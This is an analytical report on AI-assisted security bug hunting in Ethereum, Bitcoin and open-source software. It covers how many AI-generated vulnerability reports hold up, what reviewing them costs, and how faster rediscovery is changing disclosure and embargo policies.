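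The weakness that Baxevanis described in July is probably smaller now, but none of these results measures it separately. They measure how well agents build attacks, while a good test would measure how often agents find a harmful order among valid operations. Stateful tests are worth keeping even if agents have improved, because they take few resources to run and don't depend on an agent's reasoning.

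### The Nethermind bug

The Nethermind bug that Octane reported came from a missing check, though it at first looks like a sequence bug because the failure passes through several stages. Some Ethereum transactions carry large pieces of data called blobs, along with a list of the blobs' fingerprints. Nethermind checked that each fingerprint had a valid format but didn't check that the number of blobs matched the number of fingerprints.

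An attacker could send a transaction with three fingerprints and two blobs. Nethermind would accept it and pass it on to other nodes. When a validator's turn came to propose a block, Nethermind would prepare space for three blobs and leave the third empty. The consensus client could not build a valid block from that, so the validator missed its turn.

The damage appears late, but one malformed input causes it and one comparison at the start would prevent it. The attacker does not need to find an unusual order of valid steps. Finding this bug is therefore closer to what Baxevanis says agents do well, which is stating an invariant and checking whether the code keeps it.

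DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers ‘high-severity’ bug in Ethereum software* says that Octane's AI flagged possible bugs and that Guhu reviewed them. Octane does not say how many candidates Guhu rejected or how much he added to the ones he kept. The case shows that AI can help an expert find a serious bug in a major client, but not that the AI could have found it alone. Octane claims that AI makes this work ten times faster, but it sells the tool.

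The flaw affected the live network as well as test networks, according to ForkLog, and a later analysis found no attacks that had used it. Octane may overstate the damage when it says validators would have suffered inactivity leak penalties, which Ethereum imposes when blocks stop becoming final. A validator that cannot propose a block can usually still vote, so missed proposals alone would probably not have triggered these penalties.

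### The Glamsterdam gas problem

Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next major upgrade, raises the gas cost of storing new data and counts it separately from the cost of computation. In October 2026, developers cancelled a rehearsal on Hoodi, a public test network, four days before it was due to start. The security firm ChainSecurity had found that the new rules could break contracts already in use.

BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum zieht die Notbremse* explains that some contracts catch a failed operation and carry on. Suppose a wallet contract marks any failed payment so that nobody can retry it. Under the current rules, if the payment runs out of gas, too little remains to store the mark, so Ethereum undoes the whole transaction and the owner can try again. Under the new rules, enough gas could remain to store the mark, and the payment would be lost for good.

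The attempt, the failure and the mark are all valid steps. The wallet depends on how much gas is left between them, which a reader could not learn from the wallet's code alone. Client developers were already discussing part of this area in the spring, when *Glamsterdam Repricings #5, April 1, 2026* (2026) recorded a debate about whether to restore storage gas after a failure.

Contracts can also fail by running out of gas. ChainSecurity calculated that creating a new storage entry could take 110,020 units of gas in some conditions, up from 22,100. A contract that allows a fixed 50,000 units for this would work today and fail after the upgrade.

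In August, the Ethereum Foundation (2026) had written that a higher gas limit could fix most of the issues it had flagged, and that the large majority of contracts would be unaffected. A higher limit helps when the sender of a transaction can supply more gas, but not when a contract has a fixed gas allowance written into its code or, like the wallet, is safe only because the gas runs out.

ChainSecurity had demonstrated the mechanism but had not shown that an attacker could exploit any particular service. The live network was also not in danger at the time. iProUP's *Ethereum frena pruebas de Glamsterdam por riesgos en contratos inteligentes ya desplegados* cites the research group Ethlabs, which said the problems would arise only if developers released the upgrade as specified.

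The Foundation then commissioned a wider investigation. CoinGape's *Ethereum Retains Glamsterdam Gas Fee Changes, Sets December 15 for Final Test* says the investigation found about 200 problems in services such as exchanges, wallets and bridges between blockchains. Most need only a change of settings, but 24 require a new version of the contract or a move to a replacement. Marius van der Wijden, a developer at the Foundation, estimated that 15,000 of 90 million contracts might be exposed.

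CoinGape reports that the researchers used AI to help search contract code, alongside a replay of 12 months of network activity. Neither CoinGape nor BTC-ECHO credits AI with the original discovery, so the agents may have been looking for a kind of failure that people had already described, which is easier than noticing it in the first place.

A replay shows how the new rules would affect sequences that people have already run, but an attacker can choose a new one. An agent reading the code could suggest such a sequence, and researchers could then run it under the new rules. CoinGape does not report how many of the 200 problems each method found or how many of the AI's suggestions were wrong.

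On November 26, the developers decided to keep the new storage charges without further changes. The rehearsal on Hoodi is now due on December 15, which is also the deadline for repairing the most critical contracts. The remaining teams have until January 10. CoinGape expects the upgrade to reach the live network later in January, but according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), the developers have not set a date.

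## Measuring the results: how many reports hold up and what checking them costs

Baxevanis withholds his team's acceptance rate because it would depend mostly on the code the agents searched, but outsiders can't check much without it. "Almost nothing survives" in mature code could mean one candidate in ten or one in a thousand. A client team that wants to copy the method can't tell whether to set aside a week or a year for triage. He could have given a range for each kind of code without naming the targets.

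Baxevanis does quote one rate from an Anthropic experiment, in which about 86% of the 21 top-ranked reports held up. Cloudflare and Anthropic have since published results from much larger searches, though each counted something different.

### Why the code matters so much

Suppose an agent writes 40 false candidates for every repository it searches, regardless of code quality. A heavily audited client might contain one bug the agent can find, so about 2% of the candidates (one in 41) are real. A new library might contain 40 such bugs, so half the candidates are real. The agent is equally good in both cases, but a team that moved it from the library to the client would see the acceptance rate fall from 50% to about 2% and might wrongly blame its prompts.

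The rate can also fall over time on the same code, because developers fix the easy bugs first. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview searched 178,000 lines of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Of the other four, three were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026), other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said those tools had found more because they came first.

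### A thousand reports on Python packages

The 86% figure comes from *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, including Carlini, who ran the compiler project, used an agent to test 100 popular Python packages for bugs of any kind, not only security flaws. The agent read a package's documentation and code, wrote down a property that should always hold, and had software generate inputs that might break it. For example, one of NumPy's random-number functions should never return a negative number. The agent found that it sometimes did, and NumPy's developers merged a fix.

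The agent produced 984 reports. Claude scored them all for plausibility, and the researchers drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two of the researchers judged each report separately and then settled their disagreements. Of the 50, 56% were valid bugs, and 32% were valid and worth reporting to the developers. With a sample this small, the share of valid bugs could plausibly be from 42% to 70%.

The two judges often disagreed at first. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. If each had accepted about half the reports, they would have given the same verdict on about two-thirds of them.

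The researchers then wrote a stricter scoring guide, had Claude apply it to every report, and read the 21 reports that received full marks. Eighteen of them (86%) were valid. The uncertainty is again large, with a plausible range of roughly 65% to 95%.

The ranking worked well for choosing which reports to read first, but it would be a poor basis for discarding reports. If 56% of the top four-fifths of reports were valid, the agent had found about 440 real bugs, and only 18 of them were in the top tier.

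The judges also weren't experts on the packages. The researchers chose five especially interesting bugs to report, and the maintainers of one package replied that the behaviour was intended. The agent had flagged a function for calculating Easter because it sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday, but the function was using a different calendar.

### Cloudflare's funnel

Cloudflare published lifetime totals for its pipeline in June 2026.

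| Stage | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the discovery pipeline | 20,799 |
| Survived the first validator | 12,057 |
| Pool after adding findings from another source | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as misrouted or low-risk | 1,154 |
| Left for engineers | 7,245 |

About 58% of the raw candidates passed the first validator. Cloudflare has its hunters report small weaknesses that an attacker might combine with others, so it expects to discard many of them.

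AI agents did nearly all of this judging, in both the first validator and the later checks by a different model. People review each fix before it goes in, but Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the 7,245 these reviewers found to be wrong. So the 58% is the share of candidates that one AI agent couldn't disprove, which may be higher or lower than the share that are real.

The validator's rejection rate also fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare attributes this to the better background information its recon agents now give the hunters. The same drop would occur if the validator had become more lenient, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. People could find out by checking a random sample of accepted and rejected candidates.

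Duplicates also have a large effect. In Cloudflare's example of a single run on a repository of about 30,000 lines, 100 initial findings become 80 distinct bugs, a 20% reduction. Over the pipeline's lifetime, the reduction is about 65%. Much of the difference is probably because later runs find the same bugs again, since duplicates made up 39% of the combined pool.

### Project Glasswing's outside reviewers

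Anthropic used people to check its model's bug reports. In Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to the model, Mythos Preview, to search their own software, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May 22, 2026, the model had reported 23,019 candidate bugs in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity.

Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 reports. They found that 90.6% of those 1,752 were real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical severity. Anthropic paid six outside security firms to do most of the reviews and did a small number itself. The reviewers reproduced each bug, which is a stronger check than reading the report.

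Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4% to predict nearly 3,900 high or critical bugs. This assumes the unreviewed findings will hold up at the same rate as the reviewed ones, but Anthropic doesn't describe the reviewed group as a random sample. If reviewers started with the most convincing reports or the easiest ones to reproduce, the prediction is too high.

By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 94.2% valid. That figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic acknowledges on its dashboard that the firms may have wrongly accepted or rejected some findings, and calls the number of valid findings only one proxy for impact.

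VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how the rate could rise when Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, suggests that other people found the duplicate bugs while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as findings that match another of Anthropic's own. A duplicate can be a real bug, so the duplicate count doesn't contradict the rising rate.

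By VulnCheck's numbers, the count of valid findings overstates the number of distinct bugs. VulnCheck divides the duplicates by all 37,966 candidates and gets 4.4%. But Anthropic marks duplicates only in its public ledger, so dividing by the ledger's 7,349 entries gives a more informative share, 23%.

Outsiders can't repeat most of the reviews because the bugs are still secret. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the lack of detail a big problem. The ledger helps a little because its fingerprint of each report will later show whether Anthropic changed the text, but it can't show whether a firm's verdict was right.

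### How one set of reports can be 11% or 91% valid

In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects and sends its reports to their maintainers without human review. curl joined, and on November 5 its maintainers received 45 reports of security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis had rated one medium and 44 low.

Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

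- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were "just bugs", meaning real mistakes with no security impact worth announcing.
- Three weren't bugs.
- One was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Therefore, 11% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, and 91% identified a real problem. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but classified far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. He adds that curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so the reports would have scored somewhat better a year earlier.

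The developers of the encryption library wolfSSL had a similar experience. According to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), they received 74 reports. Two were false, so 97% held up, and five (7%) received CVE numbers.

The results of Anthropic's own test of the scanner looked much better than curl's. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers, who are paid to attack systems to find weaknesses, checked 97 findings from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. The scanner had rated all 97 high or critical, while nearly all of curl's were low. A bug that lets an attacker take over a machine is clearly a vulnerability, but people often disagree about whether a minor bug counts as one.

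| Source | What the judges examined | Who judged | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues | 50 reports drawn from the top 80% | Two of the researchers | Any valid bug | 56% |
| Maaz and colleagues | The 21 top-scoring reports | The researchers | Any valid bug | 86% |
| Cloudflare | 20,799 raw candidates | An AI agent | Survived an attempt to disprove it | 58% |
| Anthropic | 1,752 findings the model rated high or critical | Mostly outside firms | Real vulnerability | 90.6% |
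| Help Net Security | 97 findings the scanner rated high or critical | Penetration testers | Met the disclosure criteria | 88% |
| Stenberg | All 45 reports sent to curl | curl's maintainers | Security vulnerability | 11% |

Nobody can rank the pipelines from these percentages, because the models, the code and the kinds of bug differ, and some teams filtered their reports before anyone judged them. In a fair comparison, several pipelines would search the same version of the same code, and the same people would judge a random sample of each one's reports without knowing which pipeline wrote them.

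For a client team, curl's figure is probably the most useful guide to the results of scanning mature code, because curl's maintainers judged every report, knew the software, and would have to deal with the consequences of a wrong verdict.

### What each real bug costs in review time

An acceptance rate is easier to interpret when converted into hours of work. Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are real, and a person needs half an hour to review each candidate. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours, or 10 hours per real bug.

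If an automatic check first removes 90% of the 950 false candidates, 95 remain. With the 50 real bugs, that leaves 145 candidates, which a person reviews in 72.5 hours. The review time falls to about 1.5 hours per real bug. The reproducer rule is valuable for this reason, even though it can't settle every question about a bug.

Real checks also reject some real bugs, and the usual measures hardly show it.

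| Automatic check | Real bugs left | False candidates left | Review hours | Hours per real bug | Share of queue that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 500 | 10 | 5% |
| Removes 90% of false candidates | 50 | 95 | 72.5 | 1.5 | 34% |
| Same, but also loses 10 real bugs | 40 | 95 | 67.5 | 1.7 | 30% |
| Removes 98% of false candidates and loses 25 real bugs | 25 | 19 | 22 | 0.9 | 57% |

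The last check discards half the real bugs, yet it has the lowest cost per bug and the highest acceptance rate. A team that tuned its pipeline to improve those two numbers could end up with a check like this without noticing that it discards real bugs.

Finding wrongly rejected real bugs takes a lot of work. In the third row, the check rejects 865 candidates, of which 10 are real. Reviewing a random 100 of the rejected candidates would take 50 hours, nearly as long as reviewing the whole accepted queue, and would still have about a 30% chance of finding none of the 10. Concentrating on doubtful rejections, such as candidates that were hard to reproduce, makes more sense than sampling all rejections equally.

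Half an hour per review is optimistic. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, says a report can take hours to days to evaluate. At four hours each, reviewing the 1,000 hypothetical reports would take 4,000 hours, about two years of one person's work. The automatic check would reduce that to 580 hours.

In the Python experiment, the agent's runs cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. The researchers divided the $5.56 by the 56% validity rate to get $9.93 per valid bug. But they hadn't sampled the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports. If none of those were valid, the cost would be about $12.40 per valid bug.

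Neither figure includes the cost of people's time. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* reports that the researchers hired three experts for a later round, and that review took an average of one hour per reported bug. If review cost $100 an hour and 56% of the reported bugs were again valid, it would cost $179 per valid bug, about 18 times as much as finding the bug.

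The researchers discarded any bug that even one of the three experts was unsure about, then checked the rest themselves. This rule works well for their goal of not bothering maintainers with false reports. But if each expert had a one-in-ten chance of being unsure about a real bug, and their doubts were independent, the rule would discard 27% of the real ones (1 − 0.9³).

### Bugs that nobody found

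Teams can sample the candidates they rejected, but they can't sample bugs that no agent wrote down. To calculate the share of bugs its agents miss, a team would need to know how many bugs the code contains, which it doesn't. Cloudflare therefore doesn't claim a false-negative rate, and it considers any such figure for a real codebase speculative.

One way to estimate the total number of bugs is to run the search again. Suppose two runs find 20 bugs each, and 10 of those bugs appear in both. The second run found half of the first run's bugs, which suggests that each run finds about half of all the bugs. The total would then be about 40 (20 × 20 ÷ 10), of which the team knows 30. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and then counting how many they catch again.

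The estimate is right only if the runs are independent and every bug is equally easy to find. Cloudflare noticed that single runs tend to find the simpler bugs, so two runs would share more bugs than if all were equally easy to find, and the estimate would be too low. Cloudflare also reports that its repeat runs keep finding new bugs, so its agents hadn't found them all. Almost all of its computing budget goes to hunting for bugs, and each extra pass costs about half as much as the first.

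Coverage is another substitute. Cloudflare's pipeline keeps filling gaps in its grid of areas and attack classes until new passes stop producing findings. When the company changes a prompt, it runs the new version on a repository reserved for testing to see whether coverage changes.

A filled cell means that an agent has looked at the code, but the code may still be unsafe. In the invented lending contract, agents could examine transfers and borrowing separately, fill both cells, and miss the bug that occurs only when one follows the other.

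A team could also put old, fixed bugs back into the code and count how many the agents find. That gives a real percentage, but only for bugs like the old ones, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of the fixes.

### What an empty result is worth

What Baxevanis's "we looked hard and found nothing" is worth depends on how good the search was. Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that a program contains a serious bug, and its search would catch such a bug half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the bug exists falls from one in two to one in three:

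(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

An empty search is useful evidence, but it falls far short of showing that the code has no bugs. A second empty search would lower the chance that a bug remains to one in five if it were independent of the first. But the same model with the same instructions would probably miss the same bug again, so repeating the search that way would lower the chance by less.

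curl provides a real test. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more vulnerabilities and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort's company AISLE then ran its own system on curl. By the next day it had sent 29 reports, and within days curl's team had accepted six as vulnerabilities that deserved CVE numbers, as Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, describes.

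Fort is promoting his company's product and doesn't say what happened to the other 23 reports. But Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE started, and curl's maintainers judged the six bugs, so the main result is reliable. In November, Anthropic's own scanner led to five more confirmed vulnerabilities in curl. Some of those might have been in code written since August, and Stenberg doesn't know which model the scanner used.

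All eleven bugs were of low severity. They show that vulnerabilities remained despite the empty results, but they don't contradict the more modest conclusion that serious ones had become hard to find. A team that reports finding nothing should say which model it used, which version of the code it searched, how long the search ran and which areas it covered. Readers could then tell whether a later discovery contradicts the result.

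### Is human judgement really the bottleneck?

The high validity rates count against Baxevanis's claim that the bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to trusting the results. If 94% of findings are real, there are few convincing false reports to catch. AI-written reports have also improved quickly. In March 2026, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* described maintainers receiving large numbers of them that lacked detail. By October, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation was saying that Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better. Help Net Security quotes him as saying "that's basically job done for an engineer" when a report comes with a real exploit.

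Cloudflare's experience also suggests that machines can do much of the judging. Its agents reject, merge and prioritise thousands of candidates before an engineer sees any. The company says its bottleneck is now reviewing and installing fixes, a later step than the one Baxevanis worries about.

But a high validity rate reduces the review time per real bug much more than the total review time. If 940 of the 1,000 hypothetical candidates were real, each real bug would take only about half an hour of review, but reviewing all the candidates would still take 500 hours. Reviewers would have to check every one because they wouldn't know in advance which 60 were false. In November, Anthropic had 31,590 candidates that the outside firms hadn't reviewed. At one hour each, reviewing them would take one person about 16 years of full-time work.

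Maintainers are also receiving more reports. curl's rate of security reports doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Maintainers had to assess all 45 reports that arrived in November, and Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are far too long even when the bug is simple.

Reviewers also have to judge how severe a bug is and whether it duplicates another report. Agents still overstate severity, and duplicates made up a large share of both Cloudflare's pool and Anthropic's ledger. At curl, the maintainers' main job was to decide which of 41 real problems were vulnerabilities. They couldn't tell from a reproducer, because the answer depends on how people use curl and what its developers have promised users.

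Anthropic agrees with Baxevanis. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Its reviewers also spend time checking for existing fixes and writing the reports that maintainers receive. OSS Scanner avoids the shortage by leaving validation to the maintainers, so people still do the checking.

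Baxevanis is therefore right about the Foundation's kind of work, where one team sends reports to separate client teams and false reports waste their time. His claim is weaker for a company like Cloudflare, which owns the code, knows how it runs and can let agents do most of the filtering. Even there, most of the evidence that the filtering works comes from the agents' own verdicts.

### If finding improves faster than judging

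Baxevanis worries that the gap between what agents produce and what people verify could widen, and he refers to Carlini's argument that very fast progress is possible. *fun toys* (2026) quotes Carlini as saying that for years he thought language models were enjoyable toys with no practical use. By March 2025, he had changed his mind. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini says he wouldn't be surprised if models outperformed human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. He argues that nobody has good grounds to rule out either outcome, so his argument supports preparing for fast progress without predicting it.

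Bug finding has since followed the faster path. According to Anthropic, the best results on CyberGym, a test of whether models can find known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

Newer Claude models are also better at deciding whether a failed test has revealed a real bug, according to Carlini and his colleagues' later account of the Python experiment. In one run, an agent found that its test had passed only because the test suppressed its own errors. The researchers also expected models to write good patches in the near future, which would reduce another part of the human workload.

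So far, outside reviewers haven't kept up with the candidate bugs that Anthropic's models report. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives 23,019 candidates and 1,900 outside reviews as of May 22. By November 2 there were 37,966 candidates and 6,376 reviews, so the models had added more than three candidates for every one that the firms reviewed in that period.

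## Disclosing and repairing what was found

A bug confirmed in triage is still present in software that people are running. The finder privately reports it to the maintainers, who write and release a patch that users then have to install. Someone also publishes an advisory explaining the bug, ideally after most users have upgraded. In late March 2026, Lighthouse's developers told all users to upgrade, and the public advisory for the gossipsub crash came out within days.

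### Decisions reserved for a person

Baxevanis lets agents make suggestions but has a person decide which findings are real, which duplicate known issues, and what the team discloses and when, because he thinks these decisions need human judgement. He warns that a team that neglects this work will end up "shipping a wrong 'it's fine.'"

If an agent wrongly rejects a bug or calls it a duplicate, as could easily have happened with the second gossipsub bug, the bug stays in the live network. But unlike publication, a rejection can be reversed, because the team can reopen the report.

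The right time to publish a bug's details also depends on how many operators have upgraded and whether another client contains the same mistake. Shastry treats a fix in Geth as a reason to check Nethermind, Besu and Reth for the same bug. If Geth's developers published the details before anyone had checked, attackers could use them to look for the bug in those clients.

An agent could collect most of these facts, but many agents run on another company's servers, so using one adds a risk while the bug is still secret. Stanley (2026) suggested in an April post to an open-source security mailing list that nobody should use a language model to write the patch or the advisory for a bug under embargo (an agreed period of secrecy).

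Some maintainers ask for unreviewed reports. By May 22, Anthropic had sent them 1,129 such bugs, including 175 that its model rated high or critical. The reports were private, so people still controlled what became public. This suits maintainers who would rather do their own triage, but it would defeat one purpose of the Foundation's team, which is to spare client developers that work.

### When nobody can force an upgrade

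Cloudflare recommends being able to install a fix simultaneously everywhere the code runs. That is possible for a company that runs its own servers, but not for Ethereum, where each node operator decides when to install a new version.

The source code is public, so an attacker can compare versions to see what changed. The fix for the first gossipsub bug, for example, could have led a careful reader to the second.

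Developers sometimes hide a security fix among routine changes and explain it later. This gives operators time to upgrade, but they don't know the upgrade is urgent. Bitcoin has this problem too. The Block's *Bitcoin Core quietly patched high-severity memory bug months before public disclosure* (2026) describes a bug that could have let miners crash other people's nodes and run code on them. Bitcoin Core, the most widely used Bitcoin node software, released the fix in April 2025. When its developers disclosed the bug about a year later, roughly 43% of nodes might still have been running vulnerable versions.

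Ethereum's developers can sometimes fix a bug through a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that every node must adopt by a set time to stay on the main chain. In May 2021, the Ethereum Foundation disclosed a severe threat after the Berlin hard fork had removed it. In March 2024, it disclosed another, which had lasted from the Merge, the 2022 switch to validators, until the Dencun fork. Waiting for a fork makes sense when attackers are unlikely to find the bug first, but it would have been a poor plan for the gossipsub crash, which any peer could trigger.

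The network can be reasonably safe before every operator has upgraded. Given Lighthouse's share of deposits in August 2025, the gossipsub crash could no longer have stopped finalization once validators holding about 22% of Lighthouse's deposits had upgraded. Even if 43% of Lighthouse's deposits stayed on the old version, as in the Bitcoin estimate, only about 18% of all deposits would be exposed. Those validators could still lose rewards, which gives them a reason to upgrade sooner than the typical Bitcoin operator. For a crash like this one, the share of deposits on the fixed version is a better guide to when to publish than a fixed number of days.

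### Repairs that lag behind discovery

The clearest figures on repair are Project Glasswing's from May 22, 2026. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75 (14%), and 65 of those had public advisories. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs.

The 14% makes repair look somewhat worse than it was. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days before the finder publishes. Anthropic may also have missed patches that came without an advisory. But several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

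Anthropic says a high or critical bug takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only the bugs that already had patches, the true average may be longer, because the other 455 may include the hardest to fix.

Organisations that fix their own code have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, companies used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, and Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies fixing their own code. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Ethereum's client teams are in between, since they know their own code but can't install the fixes on other people's nodes.

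Sometimes much of the delay comes before anyone starts writing a patch. The security company Wiz used AI to help find flaws in PHP, a language many websites run on, and reported them on August 24. By then it had shown that an attacker could run code on WordPress or Drupal sites without logging in. According to the timeline reproduced in Willison (2026), PHP's team acknowledged the reports after 28 days and released the fix 30 days after that.

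Language models can also write patches, but Cloudflare found that a few of these fixed the original bug while quietly breaking something else the code depended on. It doesn't say how many patches the model wrote, so the failure rate is unknown. Cloudflare also says that more than one security team now aims to install a patch within two hours of a bug's disclosure. If a project's regression tests, which check that old features still work, take a day, a team can meet that target only by skipping them. Cloudflare expects the bugs this lets through to be worse than many of the ones the patches fix.

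Faulty patches are a particular concern for Ethereum because a patch that slightly changes how one client executes a transaction could split the network, as happened in 2016. The Foundation's nightly comparison of clients could catch such a mistake, but not a broken patch to the networking code.

Cloudflare also advises limiting what an attacker can do before the patch arrives, for example by keeping a flaw in one part of a program from giving access to the rest. Ethereum has some of this protection because it runs on several clients.

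### How AI weakens the case for secrecy

An embargo helps if operators upgrade faster than attackers discover the bug. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding it independently. Over a year, the chance is about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²), and the extra time for upgrades may well be worth that risk. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the yearly chance is 93%. Even then, the risk over two weeks would be only about 11%, so faster rediscovery is a much stronger argument against year-long embargoes than against short ones.

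People disagree about how often others rediscover the same bug. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any bug that someone had found with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such bugs. One counter-argument in his summary of the replies was that public language models are slow and expensive to use, so saying that someone else could find the bug with the same model is like saying that anyone can find any bug with enough time and money. Stanley settled on telling his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary. In May, someone wrote on the same list (Openwall, 2026) that the Linux kernel project and the makers of three DNS servers (programs that look up internet addresses) seemed to agree with his original position.

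*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes an August account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the OCaml compiler. He said a website began receiving probes about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. The probes tried disguised file paths that might give access to files outside the website's own folder. Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public repositories. He had previously thought it reasonable to release this kind of fix within a week or two.

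The timing is suggestive, but websites receive similar probes all the time, so some of it may be coincidence. Madhavapeddy's other observation, quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), is harder to dismiss. He said his own agents could find the exploit when he told them only roughly what the bug was about. Willison replied that open-source projects would need new processes if an issue could become an exploit this fast. Madhavapeddy wants faster patches and releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

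Both observations show that a bug may stay secret for only minutes once a patch or even a rumour about it is public. They don't show that outsiders will quickly find a bug without a hint. The greater danger for a client team is therefore a public fix that waits weeks for a release.

### The Bitcoin Red Team scan

In the last week of July 2026, sixteen volunteers calling themselves the Bitcoin Red Team ran AI models on 390 Bitcoin-related repositories for 27.5 hours. The newsletter inbitcoinwetrust reports that the models produced 4,962 candidate bugs and rated 635 of them high severity and 85 critical. The candidates are unconfirmed, and agents tend to overstate severity. Reviewing them all at an hour each would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work.

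At least one of the volunteers' findings was serious. They privately reported a flaw that exposed credentials in BTCPay Server, which merchants use to accept bitcoin. Within days, according to the newsletter, attackers were using the flaw to drain funds from merchants' nodes on Lightning, a payment network built on top of Bitcoin.

The newsletter says the attackers found the flaw independently, but it doesn't explain the basis for that claim. If true, it would be strong evidence that attackers can quickly rediscover a flaw. They could instead have seen a leaked report or worked backwards from an early fix, in which case the lesson would be about keeping reports and patches private.

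In August, the swap service Boltz paused its swaps after detecting attacks that used AI. Developers of Core Lightning, a program that runs Lightning nodes, received AI-generated reports serious enough that they told operators to upgrade immediately or disconnect. By mid-October, flaws in Core Lightning and the software library LDK, along with two in the program Eclair, had put up to $340 million at risk, according to the newsletter. The newsletter presents all this as a chain of consequences, but it shows a link to the scan only for BTCPay.

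### Bitcoin Core's change of policy

Under Bitcoin Core's earlier policy, published on its *Security Advisories* page, the length of an embargo depended only on severity. Developer Antoine Poinsot proposed an exception on October 16, and the project adopted it on October 22, according to iProUP's *Bitcoin cambia sus reglas de seguridad a causa de la IA* (2026).

| Kind of bug | When Bitcoin Core publishes the details |
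|---|---|
| Low severity | Two weeks after a major version with the fix |
| Medium or high severity | Two weeks after support ends for the last affected version, about a year after the first major version with the fix |
| Critical, such as theft of coins at the protocol level | Case by case |
| Easily discoverable (new) | Together with fixed releases for every major version the project still maintains |

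A bug counts as easily discoverable if someone could find it with minimal effort, for example by asking a language model a simple question, even if the person who reported it didn't use AI. Maintainers decide whether a bug qualifies when they first assess the report, and they no longer have to give two weeks' notice before publishing it.

According to Poinsot, language models had made it much easier to find certain kinds of bug and to spot covert fixes. The new policy states that an embargo on such bugs "achieves little", and it also delays the release of a fix. The delay matters because, according to the newsletter, older versions that the project still maintained often went without a fix until the next major release. An operator running a supported version could therefore remain exposed for months.

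The long embargo still applies to other bugs. On November 10, 2026, Bitcoin Core disclosed three that it had fixed in October 2025, including one that could stop miners from creating valid blocks. Support for the last vulnerable version ended on October 27, 2026, according to The Block's *Bitcoin Core discloses three patched security flaws, including high-severity mining bug* (2026). The disclosure came two weeks later, as the policy requires.

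Later that month, Bitcoin Core applied the new category to CVE-2026-117348. A Bitcoin node sometimes receives a transaction before its parents, the earlier transactions whose coins it spends, and then checks its records for them. UA.News' *Bitcoin Core developers release fix for AI-discovered vulnerability* explains that an attacker could send a transaction with thousands of missing parents and then repeat its identifier 50,000 times in one announcement. The software didn't discard the repeats, so with 3,000 missing parents, a node could make up to 150 million checks (50,000 × 3,000) when 3,000 would have been enough. Each announcement froze the node's message processing for more than a dozen seconds, and an attacker could keep sending them.

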